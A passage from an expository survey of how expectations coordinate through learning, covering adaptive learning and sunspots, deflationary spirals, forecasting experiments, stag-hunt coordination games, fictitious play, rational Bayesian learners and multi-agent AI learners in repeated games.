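| 4 | 0.429 | 0.473 | 0.427 | 0.497 | 0.612 | 0.581 |
| 5 | 0.428 | 0.450 | 0.409 | 0.539 | 0.609 | 0.610 |
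| 10 | 0.322 | 0.323 | 0.245 | 0.682 | 0.631 | 0.727 |
| 15 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.028 | 0.791 | 0.690 | 0.833 |
| 20 | 0.006 | 0.006 | 0.000 | 0.888 | 0.766 | 0.921 |

When everyone learns at the same speed, the project collapses, even though outcomes exceed the pessimists' forecasts three times in a row and the pessimists raise those forecasts from 0.30 to 0.43. The optimists' forecasts are too high by slightly more than the pessimists' are too low. In the first period, the outcome is 0.16 above the pessimists' forecast and 0.19 below the optimists', so the average forecast falls from 0.475 to 0.469. The average was already below the 0.5 threshold, and each later outcome is worse than the last.

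If the optimists react more slowly, the pessimists' upward revisions outweigh the optimists' downward ones. The average forecast rises to 0.506 in the second period, just past the tipping point, and by the fifth period the outcome exceeds even the optimists' forecasts. The starting forecasts and the map *T* are the same in both cases, so they are not enough to predict where the group will end up.

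The optimists' slowness also makes their forecasts less accurate in the second period, when they expect 63% of people to join and only 51% do. Their error would have been smaller with a gain of 0.5, but everyone benefits later because they were slow to accept the evidence. It wouldn't have helped if the pessimists had been slow instead. With the pessimists' gain at 0.1 and the optimists' at 0.5, the average drops to 0.436 after one period.

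Random shocks can push the group away from either stable point. Moll describes systems with an S-shaped map like this one, which spend most of their time near one stable point and occasionally jump to the other. A group can stay near 1 for a long time, fall into a crisis after a run of bad luck, and then remain near 0 until an equally unlikely run of good luck.

### Learning to believe in sunspots

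The theory of sunspot equilibria left open how two hunters might come to agree to hunt hare when it is cloudy, and learning offers an answer. Suppose the weather has no effect of its own, but the people in the example keep separate averages for clear and cloudy days in case it does. By chance, their forecasts are 0.52 for clear days and 0.48 for cloudy ones. The two forecasts then evolve separately under the same map. The clear-day forecast rises to 1 and the cloudy-day forecast falls to 0, so eventually everyone joins on clear days, nobody joins on cloudy ones, and the weather is an excellent predictor in their records.

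In *Learning to Believe in Sunspots*, Woodford (1990) added an adaptive learning rule to a standard model of money that Costas Azariadis built in 1981. People in the model work when young and hold money for old age, so the value of money depends on what the next generation thinks it will buy. Woodford found that the economy may converge to a sunspot equilibrium even if people don't initially believe that the sunspot makes much difference.

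However, the learners have to be watching the same sunspot, since somebody who keeps no record of the weather can't learn to rely on it. And in some other models, learners who suspect that a sunspot matters gradually find that it doesn't, so a sunspot equilibrium can exist without being a likely result of learning.

### How pessimism can start a deflationary spiral

Evans, Guse and Honkapohja (2007), in *Liquidity Traps, Learning and Stagnation*, put adaptive learners into a model of a whole economy. Many identical households each run a small firm. Every period, they forecast next period's consumption and inflation by correcting their old forecasts for the latest error. They spend more today if they expect to consume more tomorrow, and less if the real interest rate (the interest rate minus the inflation they expect) is high. Firms can change their prices, but only at a cost.

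The central bank raises its interest rate when inflation rises and lowers it when inflation falls, but can't set it below zero. In the paper's simulations, the bank aims for inflation of 2%. Spending holds steady when the real interest rate is about 4.2%, so at the target the bank sets a rate of 6.25%. But the bank's rule also produces a real rate of 4.2% when prices are falling by 2.5% a year and its rate is about 1.6%. Both states are rational-expectations equilibria.

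The two states differ in how much room the bank has to cut its rate. Based on the simulation's figures, when inflation drops slightly below 2%, the bank cuts its rate by nearly twice the drop. Borrowing becomes cheaper in real terms, people spend more, and inflation recovers. When inflation drops slightly below −2.5%, the bank's rate is already close to zero, and the bank cuts it by only about half the drop. The real rate therefore rises, people spend less, and firms cut prices. In the next period, everyone expects even less spending and even lower prices.

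The target is stable, but only locally. The low-inflation state is a tipping point, like 0.5 in the two-group example, except that people now forecast both inflation and consumption. A sufficiently pessimistic forecast of consumption can push the economy past the tipping point even if people still expect some inflation. Economists who assumed perfect foresight had found many paths that lead from near the target down to the low-inflation state and stay there. When people instead learn from past outcomes, the economy either recovers or enters a spiral of falling prices and output.

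In one simulation, the economy starts at its target, and households correct their forecasts by a thirtieth of each error. They then suddenly lower their inflation forecast from 2% to 1% and their consumption forecast by about 8%. Nothing else in the economy changes, but these lower forecasts are just enough to start the spiral.

### Why a floor under inflation works and a floor under output doesn't

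Evans and colleagues found that if the central bank cuts its rate almost to zero as soon as inflation gets too low, the economy can recover from more severe pessimism, but not from every case. If people expect prices to fall by 5% a year, even a loan at zero interest costs them about 5% in real terms, which is more than the 4.2% real rate that would keep spending steady. The policy moves the tipping point to deflation of about 4% but doesn't remove it.

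They recommend a floor under inflation, set between the two steady states, for example at zero. The central bank cuts its rate as far as necessary to keep inflation at the floor, and if that isn't enough, the government buys more goods until inflation reaches it. As people repeatedly see stable prices, they stop expecting steep deflation, so the real interest rate they perceive falls and they begin to spend again. The government can then end its extra purchases. With the floor in place, the target is the only steady state, and in the paper's numerical example the economy returns to it from any starting forecasts.

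A government promise to keep up output does not prevent a deflationary spiral, even though falling output is most of what makes a slump painful. As people expect faster deflation, the real interest rate rises and households consume less. The government buys whatever they don't, so firms produce as much as before. But a household that consumes less values extra income more, and since it also runs a firm, it is more willing to cut its price to make a sale. Inflation therefore keeps falling while output stays at the promised level. Spirals still occur when the government holds output at 99.5% of its target, because households' spending depends on their inflation forecast, which the output floor does not correct.

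The level and timing of the inflation floor also matter. A floor below the low-inflation state can create a new stable equilibrium in which the economy stays at the floor, with deflation. If the floor is in place before the 8% shock to consumption forecasts, lower interest rates hold inflation at zero without extra government spending. If the government waits 80 periods to adopt it, consumption has already fallen and public debt has to rise. After 150 periods, consumption has fallen further and debt has to rise more. After an 11% shock, the government has to spend a little extra even if the floor was in place from the start.

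These results assume that the government can always spend enough to reach the floor and that households make identical forecasts. Evans and colleagues do not predict an endless spiral, because they expect policymakers to change course well before then. In Benhabib, Evans and Honkapohja (2012), *Liquidity Traps and Expectation Dynamics*, households look much further ahead, and deflation traps still appear. A temporary increase in government spending can restore the economy in that model if it is large and short enough. Surprisingly, a temporary cut can also work if it lasts long enough and people are only mildly pessimistic. Both policies have to fit the forecasts people hold at the time, which is difficult for a government in a crisis, so the three economists also propose a spending rule that takes effect automatically.

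### Markets in the laboratory

Economists test whether people learn in a similar way with *learning-to-forecast* experiments, in which participants predict a price that depends on their own predictions. Heemeijer, Hommes and colleagues ran one in Amsterdam in 2003, described in *Forming Price Expectations in Positive and Negative Feedback Systems* (2004). They divided 78 participants into 13 markets of six and paid them for accuracy. Some markets worked like the farmers' cobweb, where a high average forecast leads to a low price. The others worked like a market for a speculative asset, where people who expect a high price buy and so push the price up.

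Both kinds of market had an equilibrium price of 60. Apart from a little noise, the price landed 20/21 as far from 60 as the average forecast did, on the opposite side of 60 from the forecast in a cobweb market and on the same side in an asset market. If everyone forecast 70, the price was about 50.5 in a cobweb market and 69.5 in an asset market.

*Price stability and volatility in markets with positive and negative expectations feedback* (Heemeijer, Hommes and colleagues, 2009) reports that prices in the cobweb markets converged quickly to equilibrium, while prices in the asset markets tended to fluctuate widely and stay away from equilibrium for long periods.

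Both markets are E-stable because the slope of *T*, about −0.95 in the cobweb market and +0.95 in the asset market, is below one in each. But agents learn much faster in the cobweb market. Adaptive learners with a gain of 0.5 who start by forecasting 70 miss by almost 20 there and revise their forecast to about 60.2, already close to the equilibrium of 60. In the asset market, the same learners miss by only half a point, revise their forecast to about 69.8, and need about 29 periods to get halfway to 60.

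Forecasters who are paid for accuracy have little reason to abandon a wrong price that they all expect, because each of them is almost right. They also earn more by following a trend if the others do the same, since the trend then continues, and the price can overshoot 60 before coming back. An earlier asset-market experiment by Hommes's group produced bubbles and oscillations in several markets, and most participants extrapolated trends. In a cobweb market, by contrast, forecasters who extrapolate a rising price help bring it down.

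The experiments therefore support rational expectations in the kind of market Muth wrote about, but much less so in markets with strategic complementarity, even though these asset markets had only one equilibrium.

### Reasoning instead of experience

People might also find an equilibrium by working it out in advance instead of learning from outcomes. Guesnerie (2020), in *Understanding expectational coordination as a major intellectual challenge*, calls this *eductive* learning and asks when it succeeds. He argues that rational expectations do not follow from ordinary rationality, because having them is rational only if everybody else has them too.

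In the first of the two farmers' markets from earlier, the price is 150 minus half the expected price. Suppose all the farmers know this, know that the others know it, and so on.

1. Nobody expects a negative price, so the price can't be above 150.
2. Everyone can work this out, so nobody expects more than 150. The price therefore can't be below 150 − 75 = 75.
3. Everyone can work this out too, so nobody expects less than 75, and the price can't be above 112.5.
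4. By the same reasoning it can't be below 93.75, then can't be above about 103, and so on.

The limits converge on 100 before anyone has planted anything. In the second market, the price is 220 minus 1.2 times the expected price. The price can't be above 220, and if farmers expect 220, the formula gives a price below zero, so the argument can't rule out any price from zero to 220.

Farmers in the second market can still learn from experience if they don't overreact. Their forecasts settle when the gain is below about 0.91. With a gain of 0.5, a forecast of 110 becomes 99 after one season and 100.1 after two. Guesnerie's condition is therefore stricter than E-stability here. It requires the outcome to move less than the forecast, whether in the same direction or the opposite one, while E-stability rules out only outcomes that rise at least as much as the forecast.

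By this standard, the two kinds of market in Amsterdam should have been equally hard, because each step of reasoning shrinks the range of possible prices by the same factor, 20/21, in both. People found one far easier than the other, as the theory of learning from experience implies. But the experiment isn't a fair test of eductive learning, because the participants had only a general description of their market and couldn't have carried out the reasoning.

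Guesnerie's second example comes from work with Evans and Bruce McGough. In a simple model of an economy whose households plan over an infinite future, they found that a general belief that the capital stock will stay close to its steady level never leads households to make plans that keep it there. Suppose households expect capital to be slightly above its steady level for a long time, and interest rates therefore to be slightly low. They save less and consume more now. If they expect the deviation to last long enough, these small changes add up, and planned capital falls outside the range that everyone had believed in. If households instead learn from experience, the economy eventually converges when the gain is small enough, but forecasts may first move far from the steady level.

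When a game has two good candidates for an equilibrium, reasoning may not narrow down the outcome at all. In the project with *T*(*m*) = 3*m*² − 2*m*³, any share from 0 to 1 could join, and further reasoning rules none of them out. But a little shared pessimism can rule out every share except zero. If it is common knowledge that the average forecast is at most 0.40, then at most 35% will join. Once everyone knows that, at most 28% will join, then at most 20%, and so on down to zero. The group abandons the project through reasoning alone, before it has experienced a disappointing period.

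### A household that learns by trial and error

Adaptive learners know how to make the best decision for a given forecast and have to learn only the forecast. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Monetary Model* (Chen, Joseph and colleagues, 2023; first circulated in 2021), a household has to learn both how to forecast and how to decide. The household is a program built from *deep neural networks*, layered mathematical functions whose settings are adjusted during training. It chooses how much to consume, save and work, and its reward is the model's measure of its wellbeing. It starts with no information about the economy and at first acts at random.

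The monetary model again has a target inflation rate and a low-inflation steady state. Which of these adaptive learners can reach depends on monetary and fiscal policy. Monetary policy is *active* if the central bank moves its interest rate by more than inflation moves. Fiscal policy is *passive* if taxes rise enough to pay the interest on any new government debt. Adaptive learners reach the target when monetary policy is active and fiscal policy is passive, and they reach the low-inflation state when monetary policy is passive and fiscal policy is active. If both policies are active or both are passive, they do not reach the corresponding state.

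After up to 2.5 million training steps, the neural-network household had learned the right behaviour in all four cases. It was less precise near the low-inflation state, where its error in the inflation rate was 5% to 9% of an already tiny value and it held 7% to 12% too little money. The central bank's rule gives weak signals there, and holding slightly the wrong amount of money leaves the household almost no worse off.

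Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to what drives the learning. In the standard analysis, a small error near an unstable state feeds into the next forecast and grows. The household instead treats a step away from that state as another experiment and sticks with it only if it brings a higher long-run reward. They conclude that an economy could end up in more states than economists had thought, including some that the E-stability test would exclude.

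This doesn't show that a population of such learners would coordinate. The model has only one household, whose spending sets the inflation rate, so it never has to guess what others will do. The researchers also restarted the learner thousands of times from random points around the state they wanted it to find, which is impossible in a real economy. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, warns more generally that these algorithms are sensitive to their settings and can settle on a poor policy without any sign of it.

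### When the people in the economy differ

In most of the models so far, everyone is alike. Moll argues that rational expectations are far less believable in models where people differ. Suppose you want to forecast interest rates before taking out a mortgage. If rich and poor households save different amounts, the interest rate depends on how wealth is distributed among them. A rational forecaster therefore has to predict how the whole distribution of wealth will change, even though only the interest rate matters for the mortgage.

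Forecasting prices in such models requires knowing the distribution of wealth as well as today's interest rate and wage, because two economies with the same prices today can have different prices tomorrow if their wealth is distributed differently. The resulting equation is so large that some economists call it the "Monster equation", and it is hard to solve even with powerful computers. Moll finds it implausible that households solve it before making financial decisions.

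Moll's argument also weakens Sargent's defence. People who learn to forecast prices from a few past prices are using a perceived law that can't match the actual one, however long they practise. They may settle on the best forecasts their simple rule allows, but the resulting equilibrium differs from the rational-expectations one. In a complex economy that keeps changing, they may never settle.

Moll sets out criteria for a replacement but doesn't offer a finished one. It should be easy to compute and match survey evidence on people's expectations, including how much they disagree. Forecasts should also respond when policy changes, because a model that holds them fixed can't be used to predict the effects of a new policy. His candidates include least-squares learning and reinforcement learning, but he notes that either may be slow.

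He also describes the *self-confirming equilibrium*, a weaker standard than rational expectations that learning can lead to. In this equilibrium, people's beliefs match the outcomes they observe but may be wrong about events they rarely or never see, a possibility Hayek had already noticed.

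## 1990–2026: Players who learn about one another

In a large market, a learner forecasts a price or an average and can ignore what any one person is thinking. A hunter with a single partner has to consider what that partner is thinking, because the partner is watching too and will use what the hunter does to make the next forecast. Much of the theory of this kind of learning dates from the early 1990s, as does an experiment in which people mostly failed to cooperate even though they had every reason to.

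### A group is as good as its least willing member

Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*, reported on groups of 14 to 16 students. In each round, every student chose an effort from 1 to 7 without talking to the others, and the experimenters then announced the lowest effort in the group. Each student earned, in dollars:

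0.60 + 0.20 × lowest effort in the group − 0.10 × own effort

| Own effort | Lowest is 7 | Lowest is 4 | Lowest is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1.30 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| 4 | – | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| 1 | – | – | 0.70 |

This is a stag hunt with seven levels of effort instead of two. If everyone chooses the same level, a student who goes one step higher loses 10 cents. A student who goes one step lower saves 10 cents but loses 20 because the minimum falls. So all seven levels are Nash equilibria, and everyone prefers the one at 7.

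Many of the students played several versions in turn. Crawford (1991), in *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results*, summarises what they did:

| Version | First choices | Later choices |
|---|---|---|
| Whole group | Spread widely | 72% reached effort 1 within 10 rounds |
| Whole group, effort free | 84% chose effort 7 | 96% reached effort 7 by round 5 |
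| Whole group, effort costly again | Spread widely | 84% reached effort 1 within 5 rounds |
| Pairs, new partner each round | Varied | No clear trend |
| Pairs, same partner throughout | Varied | 90% reached effort 7 within 7 rounds |

The second version makes it hard to argue that the students misunderstood the game. When effort cost nothing, they had no reason to hold back whatever they expected of the others, and nearly all of them chose 7. But once effort cost 10 cents a step again, the groups returned to the lowest effort, and faster than the first time.

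Group size explains a good part of the rest. An extra step of effort costs 10 cents and earns 20 if everyone else goes at least as high, so it pays if the chance of that is above 50%. In a pair, the partner must be more than 50% likely to go that high. In a group of 15, each of the 14 others must be about 95% likely to do so, if they choose independently.

Both kinds of pair faced the same 50% threshold, though, and only the fixed pairs reached the highest effort. With a fixed partner, it may be worth losing money for a round or two to show that you will choose high effort. When partners change every round, most of the benefit goes to a stranger. Crawford thinks only the fixed pairs tried to influence each other's later choices in this way. The players in these pairs had also just come from large groups that failed, so their pessimism was about the group and didn't carry over to playing in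 pairs.

In another experiment by the same economists, players in groups of nine earned more when the group's *middle* effort was higher, and lost money when their own effort was far from it. Nearly all the groups settled within ten rounds on the middle effort from the first round. In the minimum game, by contrast, effort in large groups fell wherever it started.

*Learning Dynamics, Lock-in, and Equilibrium Selection in Experimental Coordination Games* (Crawford, 1997) attributes the difference to the players' uncertainty about one another. Suppose 15 people all aim for last round's minimum of 5, except for one who suspects that it will slip and chooses 4. The new minimum is 4. If one person has the same suspicion in each later round, the group reaches 1 three rounds after that, even though the other 14 chose the previous minimum every time. In the game that depends on the middle effort,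 one doubter doesn't change the result. Crawford estimates that the players' uncertainty started high and fell steadily to zero as they learned to predict each other, but by then it had already lowered the large groups' effort.

### Counting what the other hunter did

The oldest formal model of learning about another player is *fictitious play*. *Learning Conventions in Multiagent Stochastic Domains using Likelihood Estimates* (Boutilier, 2013; first presented in 1996) applies it to AI agents. Each agent counts how often each of the others has taken each action, treats those frequencies as the probabilities of what they will do next, and chooses its best response. This is least-squares learning again, except that the agent averages another player's actions instead of prices.

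An agent needs an initial record to count from, so suppose each hunter starts with ten imaginary hunts in mind. In the stag hunt from the first section, hunting stag is worthwhile when the forecast chance that the other hunter will do the same is above 60%. If both hunters remember the other choosing stag in seven of the ten hunts, they will hunt stag, see each other do it, and grow more confident every round. If both remember only five, they will hunt hares and grow more pessimistic.

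If the two hunters begin with different beliefs, the outcome can depend on whether one of them remembers a single extra imaginary round in which the other chose stag. In both pairs below, the second hunter begins with a memory of ten imaginary rounds, in five of which the other chose stag. The first hunter remembers seven such rounds out of ten in one pair and eight in the other.

| Round | Pair 1: first hunter | Pair 1: second hunter | Pair 2: first hunter | Pair 2: second hunter |
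|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.700, stag | 0.500, hare | 0.800, stag | 0.500, hare |
| 2 | 0.636, stag | 0.545, hare | 0.727, stag | 0.545, hare |
| 3 | 0.583, hare | 0.583, hare | 0.667, stag | 0.583, hare |
| 4 | 0.538, hare | 0.538, hare | 0.615, stag | 0.615, stag |
| 5 | 0.500, hare | 0.500, hare | 0.643, stag | 0.643, stag |

In the first pair, the optimist gives up one round before the pessimist would have joined the hunt. In the second, the optimist hunts alone for three rounds, forgoing hares worth 36. It then earns 8 more per round than it would from a hare, so it recovers the loss after five successful hunts. A fictitious player can't make this calculation because it assumes the other hunter chooses with fixed probabilities, and so never considers that its own choice in one round might change the other's choice in the next.

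Boutilier describes a game where this blindness causes miscoordination. Two agents can go left or right and earn 1 if they end up in the same place. At first neither has any expectation about the other, so they choose at random. If one goes left and the other right, each expects the other to do the same again, so both switch and miss each other a second time. Each has now seen the other go left once and right once, so they go back to choosing at random until they happen to match. After that they stay together, because each agent's best response confirms the other's forecast.

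Boutilier was mostly interested in harder versions, where agents see only results and an agent that tries to go left ends up on the right 10% of the time. A run of bad luck can then move the agents away from an equilibrium they had already found. Boutilier proposed that agents recognise when they have reached a convention and stop learning. This is sensible in the left-or-right game, where both conventions are equally good, but in a stag hunt it would preserve all-hare just as well as all-stag, even though all-stag is better for everyone.

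### Rare mistakes over a very long time

Two papers from 1993 model players who keep learning but occasionally make mistakes. In *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games* (Kandori, Mailath and Rob), successful actions spread through a population, and random "mutations" disturb the process. In *The Evolution of Conventions* (Young), people respond to partial information about what others did in the past, and sometimes make mistakes.

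In a simplified version, twelve hunters pair off at random every day. A hunter intends to hunt stag if more than 60% of the group did so the day before, which with twelve hunters means at least eight. But each hunter has a 5% chance of slipping and doing the opposite. If everyone is hunting hares, eight hunters must slip on the same day for the group to switch to stag, but if everyone is hunting stag, five slips are enough to switch the group to hares.

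Eight or more mistakes happen on the same day about once in 62 million days, and five or more about once in 5,400 days. Over a long enough time, this group spends about 99.99% of its days in the bad equilibrium, wherever it started. In a large population, leaving all-hare takes mistakes by about 60% of the hunters, and leaving all-stag takes mistakes by about 40%. As mistakes become rarer, the chance of leaving all-hare falls much faster than the chance of leaving all-stag, so the share of time spent hunting hares approaches 100%.

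Kandori and his co-authors proved that in symmetric games with two actions and two such equilibria, mistakes lead players to the risk-dominant one, whether or not it is the better one for them. If a shared stag were worth 30, stag would be the safer choice, and the same process would keep the hunters on stag almost all the time.

However, these escapes can take too long to matter in practice. Even the quicker of the two takes the twelve hunters about 15 years on average. If they slip only 1% of the time, it takes about 37,000 years. With 100 hunters who slip 5% of the time, at least 40 must slip together to end the stag hunt, which happens about once in 1.6 × 10²⁵ days. The universe is about 5 × 10¹² days old. For such a group, the starting equilibrium matters far more than the one that prevails in the long run.

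The assumption that mistakes are equally likely in both states also matters. People who are doing badly may try new things more often than people who are doing well. If the twelve hunters make mistakes 10% of the time when they are all hunting hares but only 1% of the time when they are all hunting stag, they spend about 98% of their days hunting stag.

Glenn Ellison answered the first objection in 1993 by letting people interact with their neighbours instead of the whole population. Suppose the 100 hunters stand in a circle, and each hunts with the neighbour on either side and must choose one action for both. A hunter with one neighbour on stag and one on hare chooses hare, because only 50% of that hunter's neighbours hunt stag, which is below the 60% threshold. Suppose everyone is hunting stag until two adjacent hunters choose hare by mistake on the same day. Those two and the hunters on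 either side of them each now have a neighbour who hunts hare, so all four hunt hare the next day. The block of hare hunters grows by two a day and, without further mistakes, covers the circle in 49 days.

At a slip rate of 5%, some adjacent pair slips together about one day in five. The collapse, which would have taken longer than the age of the universe, now takes a couple of months. A block of stag hunters in a circle of hare hunters shrinks from both ends. If a shared stag were worth 30, a pair of stag hunters would spread instead, so local contact speeds up the move to whichever equilibrium is safer.

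*Small Group Coordination* notes that best responses combined with individual mistakes lead to the risk-dominant equilibrium on essentially any network. It then lets groups of players change their actions together, which can raise their payoffs. Suppose hunters live in clusters of four, and each has three neighbours inside the cluster and one outside. When everyone hunts hares, no hunter gains by switching to stag alone, but if all four in a cluster switch together, each averages 15 instead of 12 and none wants to go back. Their success wouldn't spread to other clusters by itself, and one mistake inside the cluster would undo it.

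This delay does not protect a group that needs all its members. If 15 hunters must all join and each mistakenly stays out 5% of the time, at least one will be missing in more than half of all rounds, and a single absence is enough to make hunting stag look hopeless. This is consistent with how quickly coordination worsened in the student groups.

### Can rational learners come to predict each other?

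A fictitious player considers only one kind of partner. A more careful learner could start with many hypotheses about how its partner plays, including how the partner reacts to what it sees, and use Bayes' rule to raise the probability of those that predict well. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer showed in 1993 when this works.

Suppose a hunter believes there is a 10% chance that their partner always hunts stag and a 90% chance that the partner tosses a fair coin each round to choose between stag and hare. The hunter therefore expects the partner to hunt stag with 55% probability, and hunts hare. If the partner does always hunt stag, each round doubles the odds the hunter gives to that hypothesis. After two rounds the expected probability of stag is 65%, and the hunter hunts stag too.

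Now suppose the hunter had considered only partners who choose stag at some fixed rate of 50% or less. The hunter's forecast could then never rise above 50%, even if the partner chose stag every time, and the hunter would go after hares forever.

Kalai and Lehrer require each player's beliefs to contain a *grain of truth*, meaning that they give some probability to the way the others actually play. If this holds, and each player chooses the best plan given those beliefs, then the players' forecasts of future play become accurate and their behaviour comes close to a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game. The result doesn't determine which equilibrium, so two hunters can learn to predict each other accurately and still both hunt hares forever.

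The grain of truth is also hard to obtain. If my partner is a learner, my hypotheses have to include my partner's way of learning, which depends on my partner's hypotheses about me. John Nachbar showed in 1997 that three reasonable-sounding requirements conflict in a large class of repeated games: each player can learn to predict any strategy they consider possible, both players consider a similarly wide range of strategies, and each player's best plan is among those the other considers possible. If the first two hold, the third fails for at least one player.

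In 2001, Dean Foster and Peyton Young also found that, in some games, rational players who are unsure of each other's payoffs can't learn to predict each other even approximately, whatever learning rule they use. When a player acts on a forecast, the opponent can see the action and may change course, which makes the forecast wrong. This is easiest to picture in a game where one player wants to match the other's move and the other wants to avoid a match.

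Prediction is easier in a stag hunt, because each hunter benefits from being predictable. Once both have settled on an action, even a crude learner can forecast what the other will do. The negative results matter more while both are still changing, and they show that no degree of rationality guarantees good forecasts in every game.

### Wrong beliefs that nobody tests

Even a learner with a grain of truth gets evidence only about what actually happens, so its beliefs about how others would respond to actions that nobody takes can stay wrong. The result can be a *self-confirming equilibrium*, the weaker standard that Moll described. Drew Fudenberg and David Levine defined it for games in 1993.

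Suppose the first hunter decides whether to wait at the edge of the forest, and the second sees this before choosing. If the first waited, the second would join, since 20 is better than 12. But the first believes the second would walk past, so the first hunts hares every day. The second sees nobody at the forest and does the same. This is not a Nash equilibrium, because the first hunter's choice isn't best against what the second would really do. Yet neither hunter ever sees anything surprising. Pessimism can survive here even though the second hunter is already willing to join, which was not true when the two hunters chose at the same moment.

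One attempt would settle the question. It costs 12 if the belief is right and gains 8 in every later hunt, as well as the first, if it is wrong. A hunter who expects ten hunts in all should try it if there is more than a 13% chance that the other will join. Hunters who are impatient, or very sure of themselves, won't. (A learner that drops a risky action after early bad luck can end up equally stuck, which researchers call the hot stove effect.)

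Beliefs can also stay wrong when people see every outcome. Ba and Gindin (2021), in *A Multi-Agent Model of Misspecified Learning with Overconfidence*, consider two engineers on a joint project who both overrate their own ability and never question it. In the simplest case, output is ability plus the quality of the project. If an engineer's true ability is 4 and the project's quality is 6, output averages 10. An engineer convinced that their ability is 6 concludes that the quality must be 4, and more data strengthens that conclusion. The engineer's hypotheses never included the true combination, so they contain no grain of truth.

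In Ba and Gindin's model, the two players can make each other more pessimistic. Suppose both work harder when the project seems poor. Each then expects more from this effort than it delivers, decides that the project is even worse than it seemed, and works harder still. Both end up thinking less of the project than if only one of them had been adjusting. Under certain conditions they settle into a *Berk-Nash equilibrium*, where each player does what is best given the belief that fits the evidence best among those the player considers possible.

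Both engineers may gain from the mistaken belief. People who share the benefits of a project usually put in too little effort, since some of the return goes to others, and the belief makes them work harder. If the payoffs instead make people work less when a project looks poor, the extra pessimism has no such benefit. In other versions of the model, one engineer's effort reduces the other's mistake.

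### Agents that predict themselves

In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) take up the grain-of-truth problem for AI. They argue that ordinary reinforcement learning improves an agent's behaviour against a record of what other agents used to do, even though those agents have kept learning since. Some newer methods account for the other agents' learning, but they often assume that those agents ignore how others learn.

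The agents in this framework predict the future, including their own actions. Meulemans and colleagues call them *embedded* because they treat themselves as part of the world they are predicting. This lets an agent detect that another agent is similar to it, as two copies of one model are, and use its own choice as evidence of what the other will choose.

The test case is a prisoner's dilemma between copies. In the version from the first section, where a lone hare hunter gets 25 instead of 12, standard game theory recommends hare. Now let *s* be the probability, in the agent's view, that its copy makes the same choice that it does. If the agent learns that it has chosen stag, it should expect 20*s*. If it learns that it has chosen hare, it should expect 12*s* + 25(1 − *s*). Stag is the better news when:

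20*s* > 12*s* + 25(1 − *s*), so *s* > 25/33, or about 0.76

An agent that chooses by this comparison switches from defection to cooperation once it thinks its copy is more than 76% likely to match its choice. Philosophers call this way of choosing *evidential decision theory*. Under its main rival, *causal decision theory*, an agent considers only the effects of its action. The copy chooses separately, so the agent's choice can't affect it, and on the causal view the agent should defect for the extra payoff whatever the copy does. Meulemans and colleagues side with the evidential view for agents that are part of the world they predict, though many philosophers would disagree.

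In an ordinary stag hunt, by the same reasoning, an agent should choose stag when *s* is above 0.6. The threshold is the usual one, but it applies to *s* instead of the probability that the other hunter chooses stag. An agent could have a low opinion of hunters in general and still be almost certain that an exact copy with the same information will do as it does. Self-prediction could let identical agents overcome pessimism without any record of success. If each copy chooses by a separate random draw, *s* may be much lower.

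To obtain the grain of truth, Meulemans and colleagues give their ideal agent some belief in every world that a computer program could describe, with more belief in simpler ones. They also use a *reflective oracle*, a mathematical device that can answer questions about programs that themselves consult the oracle. This avoids the circle in which each agent's hypotheses must contain the other's. No real computer could run such an agent exactly, and they present it as a possible gold standard. The preference for simple worlds also helps by inclining the agent to expect others to resemble it, because a world with two similar agents has a shorter description than one with two different agents.

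With a grain of truth, these agents provably approach what the paper calls a *subjective embedded equilibrium*, in which each does what is best given its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how similar the others are. Those beliefs can be wrong about actions the agents never take. Two copies that have always defected have never seen what happens when one of them cooperates, so each may go on believing that the other would defect anyway. The guarantee doesn't seem to rule this out, so agents that predict themselves could still keep defecting because of a belief they don't test.

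### When two agents read each other's intentions

Mahadew and Shock (2026), in *Intention Inference Under Execution Noise*, built agents that try to tell a hostile partner from an unlucky one. The agents play a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which each player scores 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector scores 5 and the other player 0. Noise sometimes flips an intended action into its opposite. Some agents take every action they see at face value, while others treat the partner's intention as hidden and estimate how likely it is that a defection was unintended. Both kinds learn how their partner reacts and value information about this as well as reward.

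Suppose the noise rate is 10% and an agent thinks its partner is 90.7% likely to mean to cooperate, but then sees it defect. The chance that the partner meant to cooperate but slipped is 0.907 × 0.1, or about 9.1%. The chance that it meant to defect and did is 0.093 × 0.9, or about 8.4%, so a slip is slightly more likely. In general, an agent that judges by one action alone should forgive a defection only if its prior trust in the partner is greater than one minus the noise rate.

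Mahadew and Shock ran each pairing 30 times for 5,000 rounds. Without noise, two intention-reading agents cooperated almost perfectly. At 5% noise, they cooperated clearly more than two agents that took actions at face value, and at 10% the two kinds of pair cooperated about equally. Between 10% and 15%, cooperation between the intention readers collapsed, with both players cooperating in only a quarter of rounds. Cooperation between the simpler agents declined gradually and was now higher.

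The intention readers hadn't lost the ability to recognise a slip. They planned five rounds ahead and could forgive up to two defections in that time. At 15% noise, a partner who always meant well would stay within that limit 97.3% of the time, and one who always meant harm only 2.7% of the time. What had fallen was the chance that the partner would go on meaning well at all, as the agents' records showed after 500 rounds:

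| Noise | Chance that partner still means to cooperate next round | Chance of this for five rounds running |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95.4% | 79.0% |
| 10% | 90.7% | 61.4% |
| 15% | 76.1% | 25.5% |

Once the last figure is below 50%, the agent forecasts that hostility is more likely than not over its planning period, so it retaliates. Its partner correctly sees the retaliation as intentional, trusts the agent less, and retaliates in turn. By then, both agents' suspicions are accurate. The agents had already been playing for 500 rounds, so the low figure at 15% is partly a result of this spiral as well as a cause of it.

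With a partner that plays *tit-for-tat*, which copies the other player's last action, the intention reader never collapsed. It did better than the simpler agent until the noise reached 25%, where the two were about equal. Tit-for-tat holds no beliefs, so the learner's behaviour cannot make it suspicious. But Per Molander showed in 1985 that cooperation between two tit-for-tat players breaks down under errors of any frequency, because each error sets off a chain of retaliation. In the pairing that succeeded, tit-for-tat always reciprocated and the intention reader could forgive.

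The fixed partner also has to be hard to exploit. The rule *win-stay, lose-shift* repeats an action after a good payoff and changes it after a bad one. Both kinds of agent learned to defect against it, and their payoffs alternated between 5 and 1. They averaged 3, the same as under mutual cooperation, while the partner averaged less.

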